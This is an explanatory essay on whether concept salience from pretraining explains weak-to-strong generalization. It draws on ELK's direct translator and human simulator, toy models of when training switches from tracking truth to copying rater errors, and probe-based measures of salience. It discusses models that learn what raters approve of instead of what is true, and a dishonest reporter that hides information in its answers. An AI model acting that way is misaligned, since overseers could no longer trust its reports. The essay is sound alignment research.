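# Concept salience in pretrained models as an explanation of benign generalization

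## What is the claim, and what is it meant to explain?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a vast body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. They then train the model on a much smaller set of examples with labels, supplied by people or other models, that are meant to show which answer the developers want. The labels are often poor. There may be few of them, some will be wrong, and for hard questions nobody may be able to supply good ones. Researchers call training on such labels weak supervision. Generalization is called benign when the trained model still behaves as its developers intended, even on cases that the labels missed or got wrong. One explanation is concept salience, the idea that pretraining has already given the model a prominent internal representation of the property the developers had in mind, so the labels only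 need to identify it.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on labels produced by much smaller models. In almost every pairing, the large model became more accurate than the small model that had supplied its labels, an effect they named weak-to-strong generalization. This needs explaining because training pushes a model to match its labels, including the errors, and a model that matched them perfectly would repeat all of its supervisor's mistakes and be exactly as accurate as the supervisor.

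The essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), which shares the paper's title, compares this to a student who learns correctly from a textbook full of typos. The student only considers grammatical sentences, and most typos are ungrammatical, so the student learns what a corrected edition would have taught. The analogy works well for random errors but less well for an author's false beliefs, because a student can easily learn a false belief stated in a grammatical sentence. Much of the dispute over salience is about which kind of error human labels contain.

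### Activations, probes and the gap that labels leave

The second stage is usually fine-tuning. Developers give the base model labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the stored numbers that determine how it computes) to move its outputs closer to the labels. After enough fine-tuning, the model may compute quite differently than before.

A linear probe reads a model's activations without changing its weights. Activations are the lists of numbers, typically several thousand long, that the model produces at each word and each stage of its computation as it processes a text. The probe multiplies each number in one such list, *a*, by a coefficient and adds up the results to give a score, *w·a + b*. A score above zero might count as "true" and one below zero as "false". Only the coefficients *w* and the offset *b* are fitted to the labels. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026),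 in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fitted such probes to 800 true and 800 false statements, using the activations at the last word or word fragment of each. A weighted sum can do very little by itself, so if it sorts new statements correctly, the model's own computation had probably largely separated the true ones from the false ones already. Researchers then describe the concept as linearly represented, with *w* as its direction.

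Both methods are limited because many different rules can fit the same labels. In a toy world of 20 yes-or-no questions, of which a trainer labels 10, the other 10 answers remain free, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different rules fit every label. With *n* labels on *N* questions the count is 2 to the power *N − n*, and for questions in ordinary language *N* has no practical bound. Most of those rules are absurd, but a few are sensible, and even the sensible ones can give different answers on the next case. Wrong labels add to the problem because the rule the trainer wanted no longer fits the data perfectly, while some other rule does. Something besides the labels must therefore determine which rule the model follows.

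### The hypothesis

Burns and colleagues proposed that pretraining explains why a strong model would learn the intended task rather than imitate its weak supervisor. They granted that it could learn to imitate, but argued that strong pretrained models should already have good representations of the tasks that matter for keeping a model to its users' intentions. For example, a model that can write complicated programs should also have some representation of whether a program does what the user asked. The supervisor then doesn't have to teach the model a new ability. "We simply need the weak supervisor to elicit what the strong model already knows", they wrote, and "elicitation" has since been the standard word for getting a model to use knowledge it already has.

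They called a concept that lends itself to this "salient" to the model, and they listed a good definition of salience among their open questions. As a working definition, a concept is more salient the more prominent it is in the model's representations, and the easier it is to learn from them, before any training on the task.

EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, stated the idea in terms of probability. The weak supervisor's rough habits fit the labels more closely than the truth does, so the labels are better evidence for those habits. But the strong model starts with a higher prior on the truth, meaning that it leans towards the truth before it has seen any labels. The hypothesis therefore concerns limited training, since evidence accumulates with more labels and should eventually outweigh a fixed prior. Burns and colleagues likewise expected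 that, with unlimited data, the strong model would imitate the weak supervisor perfectly.

The hypothesis bundles together three claims, which can come apart:

1. The base model represents the intended concept, that is, the property the supervisor wants it to track.
2. It represents that concept more prominently than any competing concept, meaning any other property that fits all or most of the labels.
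3. That difference in prominence is what causes the trained model to generalize well.

In the 2023 argument, the claim that pretrained models represent the relevant concept is explicit. The claims that the concept is prominent and that its prominence causes benign generalization are mostly implicit, as they often are in later work.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, formalized the elicitation story. Their strong model is a small neural network that starts with the right *s*-dimensional subspace of its representation space for each task, but not the exact direction within it. Training on a weak teacher's outputs finds the direction, and the number of examples required grows roughly as *s* to the power 3/2. That leading term does not depend on the full dimension of the input, which may be far larger. In this setting, then, the labels only point to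 a concept within what the model already represents, and relatively few are needed. However, the proof assumes the representation claim, and it also assumes that the weak teacher is aimed almost exactly at the intended concept. It does not cover a teacher whose mistakes follow a competing concept, and the supporting experiments use synthetic data.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from real language models in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took 154 saved copies of one model and 317 of another from throughout pretraining, and trained each copy on a weaker model's labels. Early copies did worse than their supervisors, but later ones did better. The copies that did best were also the ones from which a linear probe could read the task most accurately; in one case, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation. These results fit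 the representation claim well, but they are weaker evidence about causes than they appear. The student was itself a linear readout from frozen activations, so its success was almost certain to track that of a probe on the same activations. Models also improve in many ways at once during pretraining.

Some accounts of the effect do not require a salient concept. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether the student needs any structural advantage over its teacher. In its first setting, both are plain linear regressions that choose from the same set of rules, and the student sees too few teacher-labelled examples to reproduce the teacher exactly. If an obstacle to copying is enough to produce an improvement, then a student that beats its teacher is not necessarily evidence that pretraining had singled out the right concept.

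### A rater with common misconceptions

An example shows how much the three claims can differ. Suppose a company wants a model that recognises true answers and hires someone to mark 1,000 answers as true or false. The rater is conscientious and well informed but shares some popular errors, such as the beliefs that people use only a tenth of their brains and that a goldfish forgets everything within seconds. *TruthEval* (2024), a dataset for testing the truthfulness of language models, defines such a misconception as a false statement that has a settled answer and that most people still believe. Say that 950 of the answers concern ordinary matters, and the rater marks them correctly. The other 50 repeat misconceptions, and the rater marks them as true.

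The rule "mark what is true" reproduces 950 of the labels, while "mark what this rater would endorse" reproduces all 1,000. Whenever people supply the labels, a model could learn rater approval instead of truth. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already warned that a model that imitates people may reproduce their errors, and that one trained on people's ratings of its text may produce errors the raters cannot detect.

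Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe to the base model's activations, using correct labels from another source, and the probe classifies 95% of new statements correctly. It correctly labels the claim about brains as false. This result may well be strong support for the representation claim, but its support for the salience explanation is less clear.

Caution is needed even there, because a probe can succeed by reading something that tends to accompany truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes for truth or deception on three tasks in which truth and a feature that often accompanies it favor different answers. In one task, the model receives a simple sum and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer then appears in round brackets and an incorrect one in square brackets. A probe that scores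 the incorrect answer higher has been tracking obedience to instructions. All eight probes failed at least one task. In the rater example, the researcher would at least want to know that the probe does well on the misconceptions alone. They are the only cases where truth and popular belief differ, and a probe that tracked only popular belief could still score highly on the rest.

Even if the probe does read truth, the prominence claim remains untested, because nobody has compared truth with a competing concept. The same researcher could fit a second probe for "most people believe this" and might find it more accurate than the first, or just as accurate after a tenth of the examples. This would not be surprising, since tracking what people believe helps predict what they write. Sturgeon and colleagues had a Llama model play historical figures and compared false statements each figure would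 have believed with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Under the role-play prompt, the truth-probe scores of the believed falsehoods held up better for all 15 personas. So the activations carried information about who would accept a claim as well as about whether it is true. The model had already been trained as an assistant, and the researchers allow that the probe may partly track how likely a statement is to appear, so the result does not show which concept is more prominent in a base model. But it does make it seem unlikely that the starting model represents only truth.

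Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that many of the datasets used to evaluate elicitation methods contain no feature more salient than truth. A method that succeeds on these datasets could still fail where another feature is more salient than truth.

Showing that salience caused the generalization is harder still. Suppose the truth probe clearly beats the belief probe, and the company's fine-tuned model labels the claim about brains false despite the 50 bad labels in its training data. Both results are consistent with the salience explanation. But 50 bad labels in 1,000 may have been too few to affect the model, whatever it represented beforehand, or the company may have stopped training before the model had fitted them. To test whether salience was the cause, someone would have to make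 truth more or less salient in the base model, keep the labels and training fixed, and check whether the fine-tuned model's label for the brain claim changes.

### Why the answer matters

The method is meant for questions whose answers people cannot check. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a blog post by a co-author of the 2023 paper, proposes training a strong model on questions that people can answer and having it carry the concept of truth over to questions that they cannot. The co-author concedes that this involves a "leap of faith on generalization". If today's models behave well because truth is salient, that is some reason to expect the same from similar methods later. If today's results depend on the competing concepts being weakly represented, that reason weakens as models come to represent more. Burns and colleagues raised this problem about their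 own experiment. Their large models had little opportunity in pretraining to learn the errors of a much smaller model, whereas future models that learn from human text will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes, and could imitate a human supervisor far more easily. The 2025 essay extends the worry to model supervisors, since a strong model can also learn to mimic a weak model once that model's outputs make up a good share of the pretraining data.

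## How could salience decide between rules that fit the same labels?

Two of the rules that can fit a rater's labels are known as the direct translator and the human simulator, names introduced in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The direct translator answers a question by reporting what the model believes. The human simulator answers by working out what a person would conclude from the same evidence. The two give the same answer whenever the person would be right. They differ only where the person would be mistaken, which is where correct labels are hardest to get.

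### A vault, a camera and two ways to answer

The report's example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Developers first train a predictor, a model that forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions by the vault's machinery. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge each sequence by its predicted video. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake would look as good as one that keeps the diamond safe. But the predictor must represent the swap somewhere to forecast the video correctly. The developers add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay truthful on the complicated ones.

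Christiano and colleagues describe the two kinds of reporter exactly by supposing that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a network in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The predictor's net might have one variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is there. The person's net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". A direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. A human simulator feeds only the actions and the predicted video into a copy of the person's reasoning and reports the result, which will be "in the vault" whenever the video is faked well enough.

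A human simulator would mark the claim about brains true because the company's rater holds popular misconceptions, while a direct translator would mark it false. So the simulator tracks rater approval, and the translator tracks the intended concept if the model's own beliefs are correct. If the model shared the misconception, both would mark the claim true.

### Why training might find the simulator

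The most direct reason is that a person produced the labels, so simulating that person is, in a sense, the correct account of where they came from. If the person ever makes a mistake, the simulator copies it and the translator doesn't, so the simulator fits the training data better, as it would in the rater example.

Removing all the mistakes would give the two reporters exactly the same loss, the measure of misfit that training reduces, so the loss still wouldn't favor the translator. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, and Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear which reporter it would reach. They spent much of the report looking for a regularizer, an extra penalty that would be larger for the simulator than for the translator.

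Preferring the simplest rule doesn't always favor the translator over the simulator. The translator may seem simpler because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, whereas the simulator needs the person's whole model of the world and a way to reason with it. But the simulator's size depends only on the person, while the translator's also depends on how much the predictor's concepts differ from the person's. If the predictor works with atoms, the translator must get from atoms to molecules to solid objects before it can answer a question about how many people are in a room. The report makes this precise in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Its imagined observers see only cell counts for large blocks and think in terms of a few kinds of object. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its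 length grows in proportion to the pattern. The observers' rules of thumb about how objects behave grow more slowly, so the simulator is the shorter program when the patterns are large enough.

A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, though Christiano and colleagues found it more promising. The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, while the simulator has to run the person's reasoning from scratch. If the training questions are easy, however, that reasoning takes little time, and looking things up in an enormous predictor may take more. They could not rule out that a carefully chosen set of questions would make honest answers faster to compute.

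"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing the reporter for each step of the predictor's computation that it waits for. The predictor usually computes whether the diamond is safe before it computes what the camera will show, so a translator should be able to answer earlier than a reporter that predicts what a person would believe. The paper's counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, a person is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe remains uncertain. The penalty would then favor reporting the person's belief, because that answer is available sooner.

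In all these comparisons, the simulator must build its model of a person from scratch. But a predictor that forecasts human behavior already contains such a model, and the report's appendix on weight-sharing calls the reporter's reuse of it "almost inevitable" if the two train together. The researchers set this case aside because they wanted arguments that hold even without reuse. It may be the central case for a language model, because pretraining on human writing could make raters' views as easy to pick out as the truth. Whether it does is an empirical question that a later section takes up.

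### Replies on behalf of the translator

These arguments show less about ordinary fine-tuning than they may seem to, because Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case. They rejected a proposal once they could describe a possible situation, however unlikely, in which it failed. They also considered it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. The predictor already represents what is happening, and translating that representation into words may be the most natural way to answer. This is close to the salience hypothesis, but "most natural" still needs a definition.

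The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, described its core difficulty in *ARC's first technical report* as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. It later offered prizes for methods that would favor the translator. According to its *ELK prize results* (2022), it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. One family of proposals would reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some other task, since true answers should carry more useful information. But a dishonest reporter could encode information in its choice among answers that a person could not check. Another proposal would penalize abrupt changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, until it goes up between two frames and a viewer no longer sees it. The simulator's answer then flips although the events have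 hardly changed, so the penalty should expose it. But the predictor may store the world in a form where a tiny internal change, such as adding the word "not" to a sentence, means a large change outside, in which case the translator's answers would also change abruptly.

These proposals try to construct a preference for honest answers by hand, whereas the salience hypothesis is that pretraining has already created one. If that is right, some label errors should be tolerable, as Christiano and colleagues argued. A learner with a built-in preference for the translator when labels are perfect would still choose it when they are slightly imperfect. Christiano and colleagues called the tolerable amount of error the "margin of error". This margin is larger for a learner that needs fewer labels. If 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should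 do no harm, because the training set would probably contain no errors.

They suggested several ways to stay within the margin. Developers could penalize only answers that a person confidently judges worse than an alternative, so the translator doesn't have to reproduce arbitrary choices. They could also train a second AI to point out how the person might be wrong, and recheck the few labels that have an unusual influence on the reporter. These measures would probably remove many slips, but they would help less with a misconception that the rater still defends after hearing the objection.

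A commenter under the LessWrong post *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* objected that a badly graded case doesn't automatically lead training to select a model that exploits it. Rewards strengthen particular circuits, and the resulting model depends on which ones. This is a fair objection to any argument based only on which rule fits best in the end. It leaves open how long a rule with a head start can persist when another rule fits better, and simple models give some idea of the answer.

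### How many labels a head start is worth

EleutherAI described salience as a higher prior on the truth, which the labels gradually outweigh. A small calculation illustrates how quickly this could happen, though it does not model real fine-tuning.

Suppose that a rater's labels match the truth 80% of the time. The mistakes are not random but come from a rule, such as "mark what most people believe", which the rater follows with 1% slips. A learner compares two explanations of the labels:

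- *Truth plus 20% noise* gives probability 0.8 to a label that matches the truth and 0.2 to one that doesn't.
- *The rater's rule plus 1% noise* gives probability 0.99 to a label that matches the rule and 0.01 to one that doesn't.

The usual score for such an explanation is its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the labels that arrived. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The expected scores per label are

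0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.500 for truth, and

0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01 = −0.056 for the rater's rule.

So each label reduces truth's advantage over the rater's rule by 0.444 nats, on average. If that advantage starts at *D* nats, it falls to about *D* − 0.444*n* after *n* labels and reaches zero after about *D*/0.444 labels.

If the learner initially considers truth 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the rater's rule, an advantage of 100 bits (69.3 nats), about 156 labels cancel that advantage. An advantage of 5 nats, or odds of roughly 148 to 1, lasts for about 11 labels. Even enormous initial odds disappear quickly because the evidence from the labels multiplies.

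Most of the evidence for the rater's rule comes from mistaken labels. A mistake that follows the rule multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.99/0.2, or about five. A correct label also favors the rule slightly, by a factor of about 1.24, because the explanation with 20% noise gives each correct label a lower probability. If only 5% of the labels are mistaken, as in the company's set of 1,000, and the slips stay at 1%, the gain falls to 0.143 nats per label. The 100-bit advantage then lasts for about 486 labels, less than half the set. With no systematic mistakes, as in the report's case of equal loss, the gain is zero and the prior decides between the rules however many labels arrive.

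This calculation is unrealistic in several ways. The learner considers only two explanations, whereas a real model could learn a mixture such as "what is true, except in popular science". It also treats each label as independent evidence and updates perfectly, unlike fine-tuning. And there is no agreed way to convert a concept's prominence in a model's activations into nats, so nobody can say whether truth is ahead in a given base model, or by how much.

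The calculation also assumes that the learner can represent the rater's rule. The 2025 essay on weak-to-strong generalization gives an example where a stronger learner can't. A weak model is undecided between "this coin always lands heads" and "this coin always lands tails". If it generates labels one at a time, they look like the tosses of a fair coin. A stronger model may contain both hypotheses and many others but not "this coin is fair", in which case it cannot imitate the labels exactly. The essay compares this to running old video games on a modern computer, which must be considerably more powerful than the original console. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may offer less protection of this kind. They described the errors in their own weak labels as dependent on the particular example, and so harder to deal with than uniform noise. But an error can follow a pattern for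 which the student has no ready-made concept.

### The same contest under gradient descent

Gradient descent starts from some set of weights and changes them a little at a time, without comparing explanations. A model can learn one rule early and another later. The simplest case that shows this, again only an illustration, has two features and two weights.

Let *T* be +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let *A* be +1 if the rater would approve of it and −1 otherwise. The labels follow approval exactly. Truth and approval disagree on 20% of statements, so their correlation, the average of *T* times *A*, is *r* = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The learner sees truth as a feature of scale *a* and approval as a feature of scale *b*, that is, as the numbers *aT* and *bA*. The scales stand in for salience. The prediction is a weighted sum,

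*f* = *w*₁*aT* + *w*₂*bA*,

and both weights start at zero. It is convenient to write *u* for *w*₁*a* and *v* for *w*₂*b*, the parts of the prediction due to truth and to approval. Then *f* = *uT* + *vA*. On a disputed case *T* and *A* have opposite signs, so the prediction sides with truth when *u* is larger than *v* and with approval when *v* is larger.

Training reduces half the average squared difference between label and prediction. With very small steps, gradient descent changes each weight at a rate equal to the average of the remaining error times that weight's feature. For truth, the average of (*A* − *uT* − *vA*) times *aT* is *a*(*r* − *u* − *rv*). For approval, the average of the same error times *bA* is *b*(1 − *ru* − *v*). Multiplying by *a* and *b* once more, to get from the weights to *u* and *v*, gives

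d*u*/d*t* = *a*²(*r* − *u* − *rv*)

d*v*/d*t* = *b*²(1 − *ru* − *v*).

The scales are squared because a larger feature makes its weight change faster and also makes each change in the weight affect the output more.

At the start *u* and *v* are both zero, so truth's part grows at rate *a*²*r* and approval's at rate *b*². Truth leads at first only if *a*²*r* is greater than *b*², which for *r* = 0.6 means *a*/*b* must be above 1/√0.6, or about 1.29. Both rates become zero only when *u* = 0 and *v* = 1, so with enough training the model ends up following approval alone, whatever the scales.

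Now take *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. The equations become d*u*/d*t* = 5.4 − 9*u* − 5.4*v* and d*v*/d*t* = 1 − 0.6*u* − *v*. Their solutions combine two exponentials, whose decay rates, 0.614 and 9.386, are the roots of *k*² − 10*k* + 5.76 = 0. Fitting these to the starting point gives truth's lead over approval:

*u* − *v* = 1.572*e*^(−0.614*t*) − 0.572*e*^(−9.386*t*) − 1.

The second exponential soon becomes negligible, so the lead disappears at *t* ≈ ln(1.572)/0.614 ≈ 0.74, where *t* is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

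| Time *t* | Truth's part *u* | Approval's part *v* | Lead of truth on disputed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| 2.00 | 0.18 | 0.72 | −0.54 |
| 5.00 | 0.03 | 0.96 | −0.93 |

Until *t* = 0.74, this model classifies every statement correctly, including the 20% that the rater got wrong. After that, it repeats all the rater's mistakes. Its weight on truth rises at first because relying on truth quickly fits most of the labels, then falls as the model learns to fit the same labels better. In experiments with language models, accuracy has also risen and then fallen during training on weak labels.

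A model can represent a concept whose lead over its rival is still below the threshold of 1.29. Suppose that *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 1. Truth is then more prominent than approval, and a linear probe trained on correct labels could read it perfectly from these features. Training still follows approval on disputed cases from the first step and never switches to truth, because the labels always match approval but match truth only on undisputed statements. Better labels lower the threshold. With 5% of statements in dispute instead of 20%, *r* is 0.9 and a ratio of 1.05 is enough. With 40% in dispute, the ratio has to exceed 2.24.

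Making truth more prominent prolongs its lead only up to a point. With *b* fixed at 1, the lead lasts until about *t* = 0.39 at a ratio of 1.5, 0.67 at 2 and 0.74 at 3, and no larger ratio extends it much further. By then the model is learning truth almost as fast as it can be learned, so the length of the lead depends on how fast it learns approval. Halving *b* while keeping *a* at 3 prolongs the lead to about *t* = 2.9. In the Bayesian calculation only the ratio mattered, so raising the probability of truth had the same effect as lowering that of the rater's rule. Here, making the competing concept less prominent protects the model for longer than making the intended one more prominent. If real fine-tuning were at all like this, the prominence of the competing concept would matter at least as much as that of truth, and measuring truth's prominence alone would not be enough to predict a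 model's behavior.

In both examples, salience is a relative advantage that disappears with enough training on systematically flawed labels. The exception is again a training set with no disputed cases. Then *r* = 1, and *u* and *v* grow in the fixed proportion *a*² to *b*² until together they fit the labels. With scales of 3 and 1, they finish at 0.9 and 0.1. If the model is later given a case where truth and approval differ, its output follows truth, and further training on data without disputed cases doesn't change this.

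A real network differs from the linear model in ways that could shorten or prolong the lead. It probably doesn't represent truth and approval as two separate numbers, and the representations may overlap. Fine-tuning also changes the representations, so the scales *a* and *b* would shift during training, and a concept that was faint in the base model could become prominent. The toy rater makes one kind of error, which the model learns all at once, but a person makes many kinds, and a model could learn the common ones long before the rare ones. The optimizer also matters. EleutherAI trained its models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that roughly evens out step sizes across weights. In the toy model, this would make the initial learning rates proportional to *a* and *b*, so truth would only need to be the larger feature to take the lead.

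### Limiting what the labels can teach

If the lead runs out with training, stopping early is an obvious remedy, but it is hard to know when to stop. In the linear example, the loss falls throughout training, and the squared error is down by 76% by the time approval takes over. Agreement with the rater is 80% before the crossover and 100% after it. A developer who checked the model against held-out labels from the same rater would therefore see an improvement just when the model started to copy the rater's mistakes. EleutherAI chose its stopping points by performance on held-out weak labels, as a developer without better labels would have to. It concluded that confirming good generalization requires a more reliable signal than naive human supervision.

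The 2025 essay proposes weakening the labels instead, by treating each one as soft evidence that shifts the odds between hypotheses without ruling any out. That alone would only delay imitation, so the essay also proposes reducing the weight of later labels quickly enough that their total influence has a limit. It does not say how to measure that influence in a neural network.

The Bayesian example shows the downside of such a limit. If every label counts for 90% as much as the one before, the rater's rule can gain at most 0.444/0.1 = 4.44 nats on truth, so a 5-nat initial advantage for truth survives any number of labels. But the learner also has to learn from the labels that the task is about truth and not, say, formal wording. Against an irrelevant rule that matches half the labels, truth gains only 0.193 nats per label, because the average log-likelihood per label is −0.500 for truth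 and −0.693 for a pure guess. Under the same discount this adds up to 1.93 nats, or odds of about 7 to 1. If formality starts more than 1.93 nats ahead of truth, it stays ahead however many labels the learner sees.

EleutherAI tried something similar by having a trained student relabel its own training data, then training a fresh copy of the model on the new labels. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. The team expected that after many rounds, a student might arrive at whatever function was most salient to it, whether or not that function was related to the original task.

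## Can salience be measured before training, and does it predict what a model learns?

Researchers must measure how salient both concepts are before training on the task, predict which one the model will learn, and then check. If they instead infer salience from the trained model's behavior, they could conclude that truth was more salient than rater approval if the company's fine-tuned model labels the claim about brains false, and the opposite if it labels the claim true. Salience then explains nothing, because the only evidence for it is the behavior it is meant to explain. Burns and colleagues left the definition of salience open, and different measures can rank the same two concepts differently.

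### Five measures that can disagree

Linear-probe accuracy is the simplest measure of salience. A researcher fits one probe to labels for truth and another to labels for the competing concept, then compares their accuracy on new statements. The comparison is uninformative if both probes are nearly perfect. A high score may also reflect the probe more than the model, because a probe can memorize its training examples or pick up their biases. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) gives these as reasons not to rely on accuracy alone.

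Another measure is the share of variation between activations that comes from the concept. It can rank concepts very differently from probe accuracy. Suppose activations consist of 1,000 independent numbers. Truth shifts one number up or down by 1, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. Formal wording shifts another up or down by 10, with noise that has a standard deviation of 10. The other 998 numbers are unrelated to either concept, and each has a variance of 4. A probe then identifies truth almost perfectly, but formality only about 84% of the time. Yet truth contributes only 1 to a total variance of about 4,193, or 0.02%, while formality contributes 100, or 2.4%.

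The ranking that predicts learning depends on the stage of training. In the linear example of the previous section, a feature's initial learning speed grew with the square of its scale. If truth and formality fit the labels equally well, gradient descent would therefore start learning formality 100 times as fast. After longer training, the model would rely mainly on truth, because formality is too noisy to fit the labels closely. Variance also depends on arbitrary units. Multiplying one of the numbers by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten leaves the model's outputs unchanged but raises that number's variance a hundredfold.

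A researcher can also prompt the model instead of examining its activations, with or without a few worked examples. Burns and colleagues compared such prompts with fine-tuning on seven language tasks, using correct labels for both. Prompts did poorly with most model sizes, but for the largest models a prompt with five examples did about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks. This suggests that the largest models needed little help to apply the right concept. However, the researchers suspected that the pretraining data had already included many of these tasks in some form, and that this helped prompting more than fine-tuning. Prompts might also measure the prominence of popular belief rather than truth, because a base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question about brains may be whatever people usually write.

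### Counting the bits

A probe can eventually detect two concepts equally well but need more examples to learn one than the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure of both a probe's quality and the effort needed to achieve it.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a model's activations for 1,600 statements, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first 100 labels using one bit each, because neither side has a trained probe yet. Both sides then fit the same probe to those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a confident correct prediction takes almost no bits and a confident mistake takes several. They refit the probe after each block, and the total number of bits sent is the description length.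 With invented numbers for two concepts, the bit counts might be as follows.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has learned from | Bits per label, concept A | Bits per label, concept B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total bits | | 550 | 770 |

The two final probes are equally good, so comparing only those would show no difference between the concepts. The description lengths differ by 220 bits because concept B took longer to learn. *MultiContrievers* (2024), which studies document retrieval models, divides the number of bits needed to encode the labels without a probe by the description length. Here that gives a compression of 2.9 for concept A and 2.1 for concept B.

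The last measure is how many examples, or how large a change in its weights, a model needs to learn the concept by fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues suggested something similar when they wrote that the intended concept should be "natural" to the model, so that drawing it out would require little change. A researcher could train one copy of the model on truth and another on rater approval, then compare how far the weights have moved once both reach the same loss. The result depends on how the researcher adds up changes across millions of weights, and on whether the optimizer found a small change when one existed.

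Of the five measures, this one is most like ordinary fine-tuning, so it may predict well but explain little. It is useful to know that a model learns truth quickly when truth is the only rule available, but that doesn't tell us what in the base model made truth quick to learn.

### Concepts as directions

Researchers who use linear-probe accuracy to measure salience assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, where each axis corresponds to one number in the activation. If a model represents truth this way, its activations for true and false statements differ by a roughly constant vector, whatever the statements are about. A researcher can estimate that vector by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. One reason to expect such directions is that a language model's layers compute weighted sums of their input,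 so later layers can easily use a concept stored along a direction.

Finding a direction that separates true from false statements does not establish that it is the truth direction. A probe is itself a learner, and its labels may also fit more than one rule. Let *T* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *A* be +1 if most people believe the statement and −1 otherwise. Suppose that the model adds *aT* along one direction and *bA* along another at right angles to it. The researcher collects statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", for which *T* and *A* always agree. The difference between the averages then has a part 2*a* along the truth direction and a part 2*b* along the belief direction. With half this difference as its coefficients, the probe gives a new statement the score

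*a*²*T* + *b*²*A*.

For an ordinary statement, the probe's score is either *a*² + *b*² or its negative, so the probe is always right. The claim about brains is false but widely believed, so its score is *b*² − *a*². If *a* is 1 and *b* is 1.2, ordinary statements score 2.44 or −2.44 and the misconception scores 0.44, which the probe classifies as true. The probe would also work perfectly on new topics, as long as truth and belief agreed there too. Success on new topics is therefore weaker evidence of a truth direction than it may appear, which fits the failures that von Klinski and colleagues found in published probes.

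The researcher could add misconceptions with correct labels to the training set. Fitting could then cancel the belief part, leaving a probe that reads only truth. But in this noiseless example, the probe would be perfectly accurate even if *b* were a hundred times *a*, so its accuracy would not show which concept was more prominent. Linearity would not show this either, because popular belief is as linear here as truth. To compare their prominence, the researcher needs a measure that is sensitive to *a* and *b* and is applied to both concepts.

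A model can also represent a concept in a form that probes can read and still fail to use it. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts with an example from BERT, an early pretrained language model. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because both contain the same words. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations more than 90% of the time. Relying on word overlap usually worked in training, where 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap were labeled "entailment".

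*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* found that methods meant to stop models from relying on a bias can make that bias easier to extract from the models' activations.

### Linear probes before and after weak training

Burns and colleagues tested how linear the intended concepts were in their strong model. They fitted linear probes to its final activations, just before the output step, and averaged the results over a subset of their language tasks. Probes fitted to correct labels reached 72% accuracy, whereas fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. So a weighted sum of the final activations could not recover everything the model could learn about these tasks. The ten-point gap might come from information in earlier layers or in nonlinear combinations of activations, which the probes could not use.

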